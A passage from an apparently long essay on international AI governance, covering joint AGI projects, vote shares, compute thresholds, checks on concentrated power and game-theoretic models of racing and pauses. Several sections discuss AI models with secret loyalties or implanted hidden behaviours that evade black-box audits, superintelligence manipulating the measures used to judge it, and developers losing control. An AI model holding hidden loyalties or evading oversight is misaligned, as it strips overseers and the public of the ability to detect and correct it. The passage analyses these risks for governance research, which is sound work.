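MacAskill gives the United States 52% and the eight other founders 15% in total. Four of the eight (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with the United States, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential suppliers of chips or chipmaking equipment. Another 10% is for all countries that obey the rules, half of it divided equally and half by population, and the remaining 23% is for sale.

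Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or setting the values it is trained to follow, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The nine founders, the United States and eight allies, together have 67% of the votes, which is barely enough. If an ally with an average share refused, the United States would need votes from outside the group. Any four founders could also block a major decision, because six must agree and only five would remain.

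The rule on company shares could weaken this protection. Companies can buy some of the 23%, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought all of it, and the two-thirds rule counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, and the founders' separate approval would be the only remaining check. A treaty could prevent this by setting the threshold as a share of all equity, voting or not.

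### Replacing every other project

An exclusive project's main advantage is that it can take its time, which a developer with rivals close behind would find hard. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to begin with models no more capable than existing ones and find designs it could prove safe. It would then increase their abilities slowly, stopping whenever it could not prove the next model safe. MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable once AI begins to improve very quickly.

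Joint ownership alone would not remove those rivals. Bostrom notes that powerful countries would still have reasons to run their own projects unless a separate agreement stopped them. The designs differ in how they would do this:

- MAGIC's members would make cloud companies block any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's draft treaty. They would refuse to export AI chips to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to this.
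- Under MacAskill's plan, members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval. They would also have to show that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members.
- Belfield would not ban private projects. The partnership would get the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them, while everyone else bought the previous generation.

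Each of these would create the kind of monopoly that people who fear concentration want to avoid, although several governments would own it. Belfield accepts that the partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. Concentration of power is one of MacAskill's main hesitations, and he thinks well-regulated private companies might do better on that point. *Taking control* (2023) would go further and have MAGIC prevent illegal AI development by others, so the owner of the most powerful AI would also police everyone who wanted to build an alternative.

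Secrecy would make this monopoly harder to check. Hausenloy and colleagues expected that methods for making AI safer could also make it more capable, so they wanted MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They suggested that many states could join the ban while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. Most members would then own part of a laboratory they could not inspect, and would have to rely on a few others to notice if someone inside took control of it.

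Belfield argues that a partnership of several states would be safer than a single owner. A president could not easily use the AI for a surprise attack without persuading allies or hiding the plan from them, so rival states would have less reason to strike first. Belfield ranks the partnership above a national project and a private one for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but below both for feasibility. These rankings are judgements, and the partnership's rules weaken the case for them, because Washington would probably make the decisions and only consult its partners, who could complain or leave. An ally that left would stop paying, but the data centres would stay in the United States.

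MacAskill's plan does more to guard against the host country. Half of the compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could turn off the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted weights, and at least six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would protect stored weights better than it would protect a model already running in an American data centre. As with the multi-sovereign plan, the host's engineers might find a way to disable the switches.

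The same arrangements affect proliferation. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* commented that it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading among the members of such a project. With the invented 0.1% yearly risk per holder used earlier, a project that remained the only holder of its model would have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If it gave full copies to nine founders who acted independently, the yearly chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would be about 0.9%.

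Belfield considers having the partnership run the model itself and sell access, or send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, much as an enrichment plant supplies fuel to nuclear power stations. The second approach would give members more independence, but someone would have to monitor every licensee.

### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom would use company law to avoid many of these new arrangements. Investors and courts already understand shares, and governments could buy them without first negotiating a treaty. He also hopes that if wealthy and influential people in many countries owned part of an AI company, they would oppose attempts to seize or sabotage it.

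Bostrom describes two versions of the plan and does not choose between them. In one, several AI companies would compete, much as they do now. In the other, the host government would favour a single company and could restrict its competitors, which would make this version close to an exclusive project.

He argues that this would spread ownership more fairly than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. Both distributions are extremely unequal. The comparison also assumes that ownership of AI shares would resemble that of shares in general.

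It also measures wealth better than control. Bostrom suggests that a company could have three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 999 of its 1,000 shares were in the lowest class and one was in the highest, the owner of that one share would have 0.1% of the shares but a majority of the votes (1,000 of 1,999). Bostrom's figures are illustrations, and he would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread. But he also suggests that founders could get the most powerful shares, which might leave a few people in control of a company that millions owned.

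The host government would still have power over everyone. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict sales of the best AI to other countries, and that China might therefore keep its own projects. The American order of June 2026 denied two of Anthropic's models even to the company's foreign employees, so owning shares might not have secured access either.

Bostrom would make seizure harder by putting some data centres abroad and giving other governments cryptographic keys. With nine governments, for example, the data centres might keep running only while at least four sent regular approvals. Halting them would then take six governments. This would help shareholders bargain with a host that broke its promises. It would do less for people in poor countries who own no shares, though Bostrom suggests that their governments or charities could buy some for them.

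### Adding a competitor

Abecassis and colleagues see a joint project as a way for middle powers to avoid two kinds of weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can raise prices, withhold the best models or cut off access. If they use less AI to stay independent, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but a group could keep some choice.

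Sharing costs makes sense because training a model costs the same no matter how many countries use it. Abecassis and colleagues projected the costs of the leading training run and the leading compute cluster as follows.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

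A group of rich countries could afford these sums, but a laboratory's yearly budget is far larger than the cost of one run, because it needs many experiments and several large runs. The projections may also be too low. They assume that past growth rates will continue, and Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, whereas the blueprint's growth rate would give about $38 billion in 2030. Some of the difference may arise because the higher figure counts a whole data centre, while the lower one counts only the part of its working life that one run uses. States that could afford a project at the lower figure might not be able to afford it at the higher one.

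The European Union had committed over €20 billion to AI computing and planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. If each chip matched one H100, the five together would have less than half the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, though newer chips would provide more. Most of the chips would come from American companies, so the US government could limit the project's growth.

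Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about talent. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. This probably overstates how many the project could hire, because it includes people who moved to the United States and may be happy there. The plan therefore relies on new research ideas and on making AI reliable enough for governments and hospitals, rather than on matching American spending.

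The project might be useful without leading. If members had had their own model, even one some months behind, they could have fallen back on it during the American cut-off in June 2026. Their combined weight could also help them negotiate over international rules. But a model that far behind would do little to stop an American or Chinese developer that gained a decisive advantage. The project would have to come close to the leaders to act as a check on them, and they might then take less care over safety to stay ahead.

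Abecassis and colleagues hope for the opposite effect. A public project committed to responsible development might attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private laboratories, and companies might then improve their practices to keep staff. This is possible, but companies may respond more strongly to the threat of losing their market than to the threat of losing some researchers.

A new frontier developer also adds a holder. In the earlier calculation, a sixth holder would raise the chance of a catastrophe over 20 years from 9.5% to 11.3%. That added risk is small compared with the benefit if the newcomer makes domination much less likely. The risk would be higher if every member got its own copy of the weights, and if the project published them, the number of holders would have no limit. Abecassis and colleagues leave this choice to the founders and assume for illustration that members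 would license the models.

### What governments had started by December 2026

Europe made the clearest move towards joint ownership in December 2026. On 2 December the French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), a shared laboratory for frontier research, in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Seven European countries back the non-profit lab, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). It will get computing time on public machines and €800 million from private partners over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

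EFAI is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers by adding a competitor. The private commitment averages €160 million a year, while a single leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027, according to the blueprint's forecast. Public computing time will cover some of the difference, but a laboratory of this size will probably have to specialise or find much cheaper methods.

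Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that eight large European companies made a separate pledge at the same Paris summit to work together on AI projects under a Franco-Dutch initiative. The pledge gives governments no share in what the companies build. President Macron told the summit that Europe could "win this race". That aim is more ambitious than the blueprint's, and more likely to make those in the lead hurry if Europe ever gets close.

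## Checks on whoever holds the controls

A body that could stop the spread of dangerous AI would need the power to find hidden chips, enter data centres and switch off other people's systems. If it also ran the best AI, it could use those powers to rule. Any strong inspectorate or joint project raises this problem, even if several governments own it.

### Ruling without other people's help

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who ordered an illegal crackdown would need soldiers to carry it out, officials to process the arrests and engineers to keep the networks running, and if enough of them refused, the crackdown would fail. AI that could do those jobs would remove the need for their cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this the central argument of their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They warned about AI systems that obey an institution's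 leader even when doing so is illegal, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to AI capabilities that would help it seize power.

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes several ways such a coup might work. A government could openly train military AI to obey the head of state. A company could build a hidden loyalty into models that the army later uses. A group with much better hacking tools could take over or disable many military systems at once. The force might not have to be large, because a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Mature democracies almost never have coups, but that record is weak evidence about plotters who don't need willing soldiers, because past plotters did.

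Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Hadshar imagined a United States where everyone can still vote but elections no longer decide much. Small groups in the parties choose the candidates, relying on AI systems that favour the companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over what the state will hand out, and voters go along with it because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. People can no longer gain leverage by striking because the economy doesn't need their labour.

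This is an illustration, not a forecast, and Hadshar accepts that power might stay distributed. Automated research might not give any developer a lasting lead, and people who wanted to seize power might not trust AI that could turn on them. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar adds that one person would be unlikely to end up in sole charge without seizing power at some point. But the best time to prevent a seizure may be much earlier, when the process still looks like a gradual weakening of checks.

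### One Western project or several

The 2024 essay *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. Later that year, Davidson and Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published by Forethought, weighed four main effects to assess whether merging Western AI development into one project would be a good idea.

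| Effect of merging | Why it might help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | No Western rival would be left | Regulation could slow several projects, and competition can also reward safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause | China might merge its own projects or blockade Taiwan |
| Theft of weights | There would be fewer systems to guard, with more government help | A bigger prize would attract stronger attackers |
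| Concentration of power | Good design could limit the project's powers | No rival could expose its misconduct or offer customers an alternative |

Having more developers makes theft more likely, because a thief who wants a dangerous model needs to break into only one of them. If four projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing their weights in a year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be 18.5%. A single project would be safer unless extra attention from spies raised its risk above 18.5%. Davidson and Hadshar think merging the projects would do more to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to do so after a merger. Merging might therefore reduce proliferation without stopping China from getting the weights.

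Davidson and Hadshar's best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that merging AI projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. They had seen no plan that would stop a hugely powerful project from ignoring its own rules. A government can reverse a policy of sharing access, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentration in return for less racing. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that merging would reduce racing, though, because they expect China to speed up in response.

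They also think that the design of the projects matters more than their number. For example, a law could limit a single project to initial training and safety tests, and make it share nearly all its abilities with private companies that would adapt and sell the models. With several projects, the leader might have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the growth rates used earlier, rivals could then buy roughly what the leader had six to 14 months before. This would limit the leader's advantage, but more organizations would have powerful weights.

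### If the first project became a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an explicitly unfinished research note, describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project would decide what its AI should obey, and its governing board would probably make the final decision. If the AI then improved quickly enough, the project might be able to disarm other states or stop them from building superintelligence. After that, everyone else would have only as much power as the project chose to give them. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project still needs outsiders.

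A company is the least likely to gain control of superintelligence, because its own government could take it over by force. A company that did gain control would be badly suited to the role, because company boards have never had to govern political power, and a chief executive with superintelligence could outwit or ignore the board. The note therefore argues that a project led by several governments would be better, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

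An AI project run by a consortium of governments would face weaker outside checks than one run by a single leading state. Other countries could threaten a single state with war or refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment, but a consortium might contain the whole chip supply chain and have few strong adversaries left. Adding members makes it harder for one of them to take over the project, but easier for the project to dominate countries outside it.

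The note would limit voting power to a coalition of democracies, partly because the US government would probably reject a body that represented everyone. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people gains eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This reasoning values every tenfold increase equally, and someone who cares about each excluded person would object that more than seven billion people would still have no vote.

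### Separating the rule-makers, inspectors and enforcers

A body that writes the rules, looks for violations and punishes them could exempt itself, overlook its own abuses and punish anyone who complained. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) shows how a US government project might divide these powers. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or reject the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks were not judging their own work. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause, and staff who disagreed with a decision could object anonymously through a representative.

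This protection depends on how independent the bodies are. In one of Hadshar's invented scenarios, an AI company holds only three of the nine seats on an American oversight council but supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block the company's merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails.

Oversight bodies that rely on the same AI adviser could all fail together. To illustrate with invented figures, if a board, an inspectorate and a court each missed a particular abuse 20% of the time and judged independently, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all relied on the same AI adviser, and there was a 10% chance that someone had corrupted it so that they all missed the abuse, the figure would rise to 10.7%. Separate bodies therefore need advice from different suppliers. They also need human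 staff, since a channel for dissent is useless once AI has replaced the people who might dissent.

### Shared keys and scattered sites

MacAskill and Bostrom would both divide the keys to an AI project among governments, so that no single government could run it alone. But a government could renew its permission every week without knowing that another member was using the model to track journalists. To prevent this, keyholders would need records of how each member used the system. Governments would resist sharing those records because doing so would reveal military and commercial secrets.

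Spreading the hardware across countries makes it harder for one government to seize all of it, as the planners of 1946 recognised for nuclear plants. Hadshar suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. But a site abroad adds little protection if an American company can control it remotely or if its chips need regular approval from Washington. If each site holds the model's weights, thieves also have more places to attack. Countries could reduce that risk by each hosting only part of an encrypted model, but then no site could keep running the model if the others shut down.

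### Looking for hidden loyalties

Audits could stop a coup before it began by revealing that a model secretly serves its developer, a politician or a foreign state, but current methods are unreliable. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits without inside access mostly missed narrow secret loyalties, while checks on the training data could find them. *AuditBench* (Conmy, 2026), a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, showed that auditing success varied greatly with how the behaviour was trained into the model.

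A clean result from a weak audit proves little. Suppose one model in ten had a hidden loyalty and audits never raised false alarms. If an audit caught 90% of hidden loyalties, the risk for a model that passed would fall from 10% to about 1%. If it caught only 10%, the risk would still be about 9%. Better audits need access to training data and records, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so states may refuse to let foreign auditors see them.

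An audit for secret loyalties would also miss loyalties that are openly declared. A military model whose published instructions required it to obey the president in everything would pass. Hadshar suggests training AI to follow the law instead, though a ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law.

Audits can also shift power from one group to another. Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-meaning company might secretly add a way to disable its AI if a government tried to use it to seize power. An audit that removed this feature would reduce the danger from the company but increase the danger from the government. An off switch that several institutions openly shared would be better than one that depended on a company's good intentions.

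### Publication and courts

Publication rules would require developers to disclose what their systems can do, who uses them and what instructions they follow. Parliaments and rivals could then respond before a lead became decisive. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report to a project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a listed dangerous ability appears, and whenever effective compute grows by a set amount. In 2025, OpenAI's own framework set that amount at a doubling, Anthropic's at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold increase. At the slower growth rate used earlier, a doubling takes about four months and a sixfold increase takes nearly 11 months.

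Reports to leaders don't help if the leaders are the ones misusing their control, so some of the information must go to outsiders. Publishing everything could help attackers, but officials can use secrecy as an excuse to hide abuses. A parliamentary committee could receive the full report while the public gets a summary, though this works only if the committee is independent and understands the report.

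Courts can protect staff who report wrongdoing and order a project to stop, but they need evidence and officials who will carry out their orders. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a secret algorithm that estimated whether an offender would commit another crime. The court required warnings about the tool's limits and left the final decision to judges, but it could not make the developer disclose how the algorithm worked. That algorithm was a simple statistical model, and a court would find a frontier system much harder to examine. The problem is worse between states, because no international court can force a superpower to obey.

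### The right to leave

A member that can leave a joint project can threaten to take its money, staff and chips with it. The threat's effect on the leader depends on what the member could build afterwards. If the member keeps the model weights, its departure creates another independent holder of the model. If it doesn't, it may fall too far behind for the threat to matter.

MacAskill's Intelsat-style project shows the difference between countries leaving alone and leaving together. Half of its compute would be in the eight allied countries, so each would have 6.25% of the total if their shares were equal. The table uses the earlier formula for how far followers lag behind a leader, and assumes that those who leave keep their chips and know as much as those who stay.

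| Allies that leave | Compute left in the project, compared with theirs | Their lag at slower progress | Their lag at faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 times | 16 months | 6.5 months |
| 4 | 3 times | 6.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 8 | Equal | None | None |

One dissatisfied ally could do little by leaving the project, but several together could become a serious rival. Their real lag behind the project would probably be longer than estimated, since the best staff might stay and the project could cut off their supply of new chips. The threat to leave is most useful early, before the project has built something its members cannot match.

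An agreement could keep some limits in force after a member left, including inspections and security rules for any model weights it held. The MIRI draft treaty would go further by taking away a departing country's large chip clusters. That would stop a state from using membership to prepare for a race, but it would also make the right to leave almost useless as a check on the leaders.

### Expiry dates

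Rome gave its dictators full emergency powers for at most six months, and only to preserve the constitution. In the best-known case, which Rost recounts, Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in 16 days in 458 BC and resigned at once. The time limit worked because a dictator was not vastly stronger than everyone else, belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and would suffer if he refused. In the twentieth century, emergency powers often outlasted their original limits.

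Forethought's note on world government also favours temporary terms, because nobody yet knows how to design one well and later AI might help. But renegotiation benefits whoever is strongest when the terms expire. If an agreement ended while the leading state still had the data centres, that state would keep its power without its obligations. It would be safer if only a project's permission to operate expired. The project would then have to stop unless its members renewed that permission, while security rules and inspection would stay in force.

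Even an expiry date on the project's mandate could become a formality if hospitals and banks depended on the project's AI, because members might not dare to let the mandate lapse. Rost describes a related problem, where legislatures keep giving a system more tasks because it performs well, until they have little left to decide. Governments would need other working ways to run essential services before the expiry date could be a real check.

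### Whether safety requires a monopoly

Checks can weaken the body that is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. An inspector who discovered an imminent attack might need to act within an hour, long before nine governments could agree. Concentrating power would also have three benefits, which Hadshar's profile acknowledges. A sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety. Misuse of biological weapons would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, and the great powers could no longer fight each other if one country held all the power.

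Hadshar replies that regulation, cooperation between states and better safety methods could reduce these risks without a monopoly. The struggle to become the monopolist could also be more dangerous than ordinary competition, because every loser would expect to be powerless afterwards. These arguments are strong against creating a monopoly, but weaker if one already exists and breaking it up would spread dangerous capabilities.

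Policing proliferation mainly justifies centralising the power to stop AI projects, not the power to use the best AI. For example, a small inspectorate could order an immediate halt, but a larger group of states would have to approve extending it beyond a few days. The inspectorate would not need to own a frontier model or control an army. Keeping the two powers separate might not work if cheats used AI so capable that inspectors needed equally capable AI to catch them.

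### Whether anyone could check a superintelligence

Rost doubts that institutions built for humans could restrain a superintelligent authority, even one that broadly tried to do its job. To examine this, Rost considers such a system with a limited mandate, which people can override and whose authority they must periodically renew, and tests the arrangement on six criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
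|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens judge the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others make it explain itself and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest its power, even when it behaves well? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
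| Subsidiarity | Does it leave other decisions to lower levels of government? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

Rost also argues that several checks on a superintelligence would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. These checks depend on people being able to tell whether the bank is doing well. If a superintelligence's reasoning were beyond human understanding, people could not tell whether it was doing well, and it might also manipulate the measures they used to judge it.

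One objection is that criteria from democratic theory were bound to reject a ruler that nobody can understand. Rost answers that they don't reject everything, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. This answers only part of the objection, because Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. Some of the failures therefore follow from the definition. Whether real AI would reach that point is a separate question.

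Rost's test concerns an AI that governs, but people who controlled a superintelligence could have much the same advantage. A judge can understand a dictator's motives and still fail to see through a plan that the dictator's AI designed. Hadshar concedes in her profile that if one developer had exclusive access to godlike AI, that developer would arguably decide what happened next. Audits and courts are therefore most useful before anyone gains such an advantage.

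Institutions could also keep the gap small by using advanced AI themselves. Rost suggests that several AI systems could check one another. They would need to come from different developers, because systems from the same developer might share a hidden flaw. If parliaments and courts relied on hosted models, the provider could withdraw the service or tamper with it. Giving them their own copies of the models would remove that dependence, but it would also give thieves more copies to steal.

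## Why states would join and stay

Checks on an international body achieve little if the leading states never join it, or leave once they are ahead. A government will compare what it gets as a member with what it could get by racing alone, and will do so again whenever its prospects change.

### A game of racing and restraint

Suppose two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs below are invented, and the first number in each pair is the first state's.

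| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First state races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second state holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If the second state races, the first gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for the first state either way, and the same is true for the second. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A bare promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

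An agreement can change the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*. A cheat that escapes detection gets *W*, the payoff from racing alone. If inspectors catch it, the other state races too, so the cheat gets the lower payoff *L* and also pays a penalty *f*. Members receive shared benefits worth *b*, which a cheat loses when caught. If mutual restraint is worth *C*, keeping the agreement beats breaking it when

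*C* + *b* > (1 − *d*) × (*W* + *b*) + *d* × (*L* − *f*).

Solving for *d* gives the lowest chance of detection that will deter cheating:

*d* > (*W* − *C*) ÷ (*W* − *L* + *b* + *f*).

| Terms of the agreement | Detection needed if racing alone is worth 4 | Detection needed if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No benefits or penalty | 33% | 78% |
| Benefits worth 1 | 25% | 70% |
| Benefits worth 1 and a penalty of 2 | 17% | 58% |

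Modest inspections can deter a state that would gain little by cheating. But if superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, inspectors must catch most violations, and early enough for other states to respond. Those states must also be able to impose the penalty on a violator that has already gained a lead.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests penalties that increase with the offence. After a first breach, a state would have to fix the problem and accept closer monitoring. After serious or repeated breaches, members could restrict exports to the offender and cut it off from shared computing power. A mild first step is sensible because a state that expects a severe penalty for an honest mistake will try to hide the mistake. The most extreme penalty would be sabotage, which risks war.

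### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong game. They start from two assumptions that supporters of an American race tend to make. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption. Their argument is that anyone who accepts both should consider a race far too dangerous, for three reasons:

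- A rival that saw its nuclear deterrent about to fail might attack the project before it was finished. If the rival could steal the research instead, it would keep pace and the race would gain the leader nothing.
- The developer might lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. A decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop controls.
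- Whoever commanded the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, parliament and army. An American victory could therefore end American democracy.

On this view, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too, so they face a *trust dilemma*. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, but the text makes the intended order clear.) Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither state would gain by changing course alone.

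These payoffs also show how much trust the states need. If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect inspections could sustain an agreement. But the required trust rises quickly if mutual restraint is worth less. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

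A rational state could still choose to race. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will accept the 10% risk to all humanity to avoid the 20% risk to itself. An agreement would reverse that choice if it convinced Washington that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10%.

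Earlier arms control often failed over inspections. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal secrets that help an attacker. The problem is smaller when inspectors can easily tell the weapon from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on the technology behind the weapon. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. That looks less likely in 2026, when AI companies sell their strongest systems to ordinary businesses and are trying to automate AI research with the same technology.

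### When each side expects to win

Katzke and Futerman concede that China might tolerate an American project if it thought it could win the race itself. They reply that the race would then have to be very close, with no time to spare for safety. This is a good reason for governments to avoid such a race, but a government that expects to win may race anyway.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a way to work out when it would. The model gives cooperation a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0. Let winning be worth *V*, let *p* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and let *w* be the chance of winning for the state that breaks the agreement first. If losing is also worth nothing, keeping the agreement is better when

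1 > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *V*.

Suppose winning is worth twice as much as cooperation and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A state will keep the agreement only if it thinks its chance of winning is below 62.5%. With fast detection, the first state to cheat might have little more than an even chance of winning, so the agreement would hold. If detection were slow and cheating first gave a 65% chance, both states would want to cheat first. Overconfidence has the same effect, because a government acts on the odds it believes. Rendall and colleagues warn that two sides could go to war because each believed it had a good chance of winning.

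If winning were worth five times as much as cooperation, a state with only a 50% chance of winning would still cheat unless it put the risk of catastrophe above 60%. The argument of The Manhattan Trap therefore depends on governments fearing a race and not valuing victory too highly. Its third danger, concentrated power at home, may also frighten some leaders less than others. A president who wanted to escape the control of Congress might see it as a reason to race, and the Chinese Communist Party does not govern a liberal democracy that a race could undermine.

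*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of game in one model. Two states choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The best choice depends on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible. Four situations can result.

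| Situation | Leading state | Following state | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear catastrophe more than defeat |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the other to | Pauses if it expects the other to | Both prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader can afford caution, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |

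Preemption is most likely when two rivals are nearly level. A pause becomes easier if the loser would still share in the gains, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built at all. Roussel and colleagues accept that room for a pause is limited now, but they think it is growing as fear of losing control spreads. Their evidence is mainly open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. That is weak evidence of what governments believe. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

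### How a pause could weaken over time

An agreement that both states want at first may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both states keep adding computing power. As that power grows, a state that cheated could make up lost ground faster, which leaves the other less time to respond and makes more monitoring necessary. The pause can survive only while the burden of monitoring on each state is no greater than its gains from cooperating.

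In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind. It gets about four fifths of its early progress by learning from the leader, so it would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, it would take less than six months. The agreement becomes unsustainable when this response time falls below about seven months.

| Conditions | How long cooperation can last |
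|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both states also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

None of these periods is close to the five-year pause in Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test. The numbers are illustrative and depend on assumed values for what each state wants, so the exact months mean little. The mechanism is more persuasive, and it suggests that an agreement to stop training should also limit the number of new chips, because growth in computing power shortens the response time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equality between rivals might prevent one of them from dominating the world, but in this model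 it makes a pause harder to keep.

### Four ways to govern the holders

Two-player models leave out most governments. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare a wider range of arrangements without solving a mathematical model. They sort the arrangements by who enforces the rules (professional groups, states or international bodies) and by whether the rules apply to developing, spreading or using the technology. They assume that advanced AI will have both military and civilian uses. They also expect governments to play a growing part in developing it, and to judge any agreement by how exposed they would be if the agreement collapsed.

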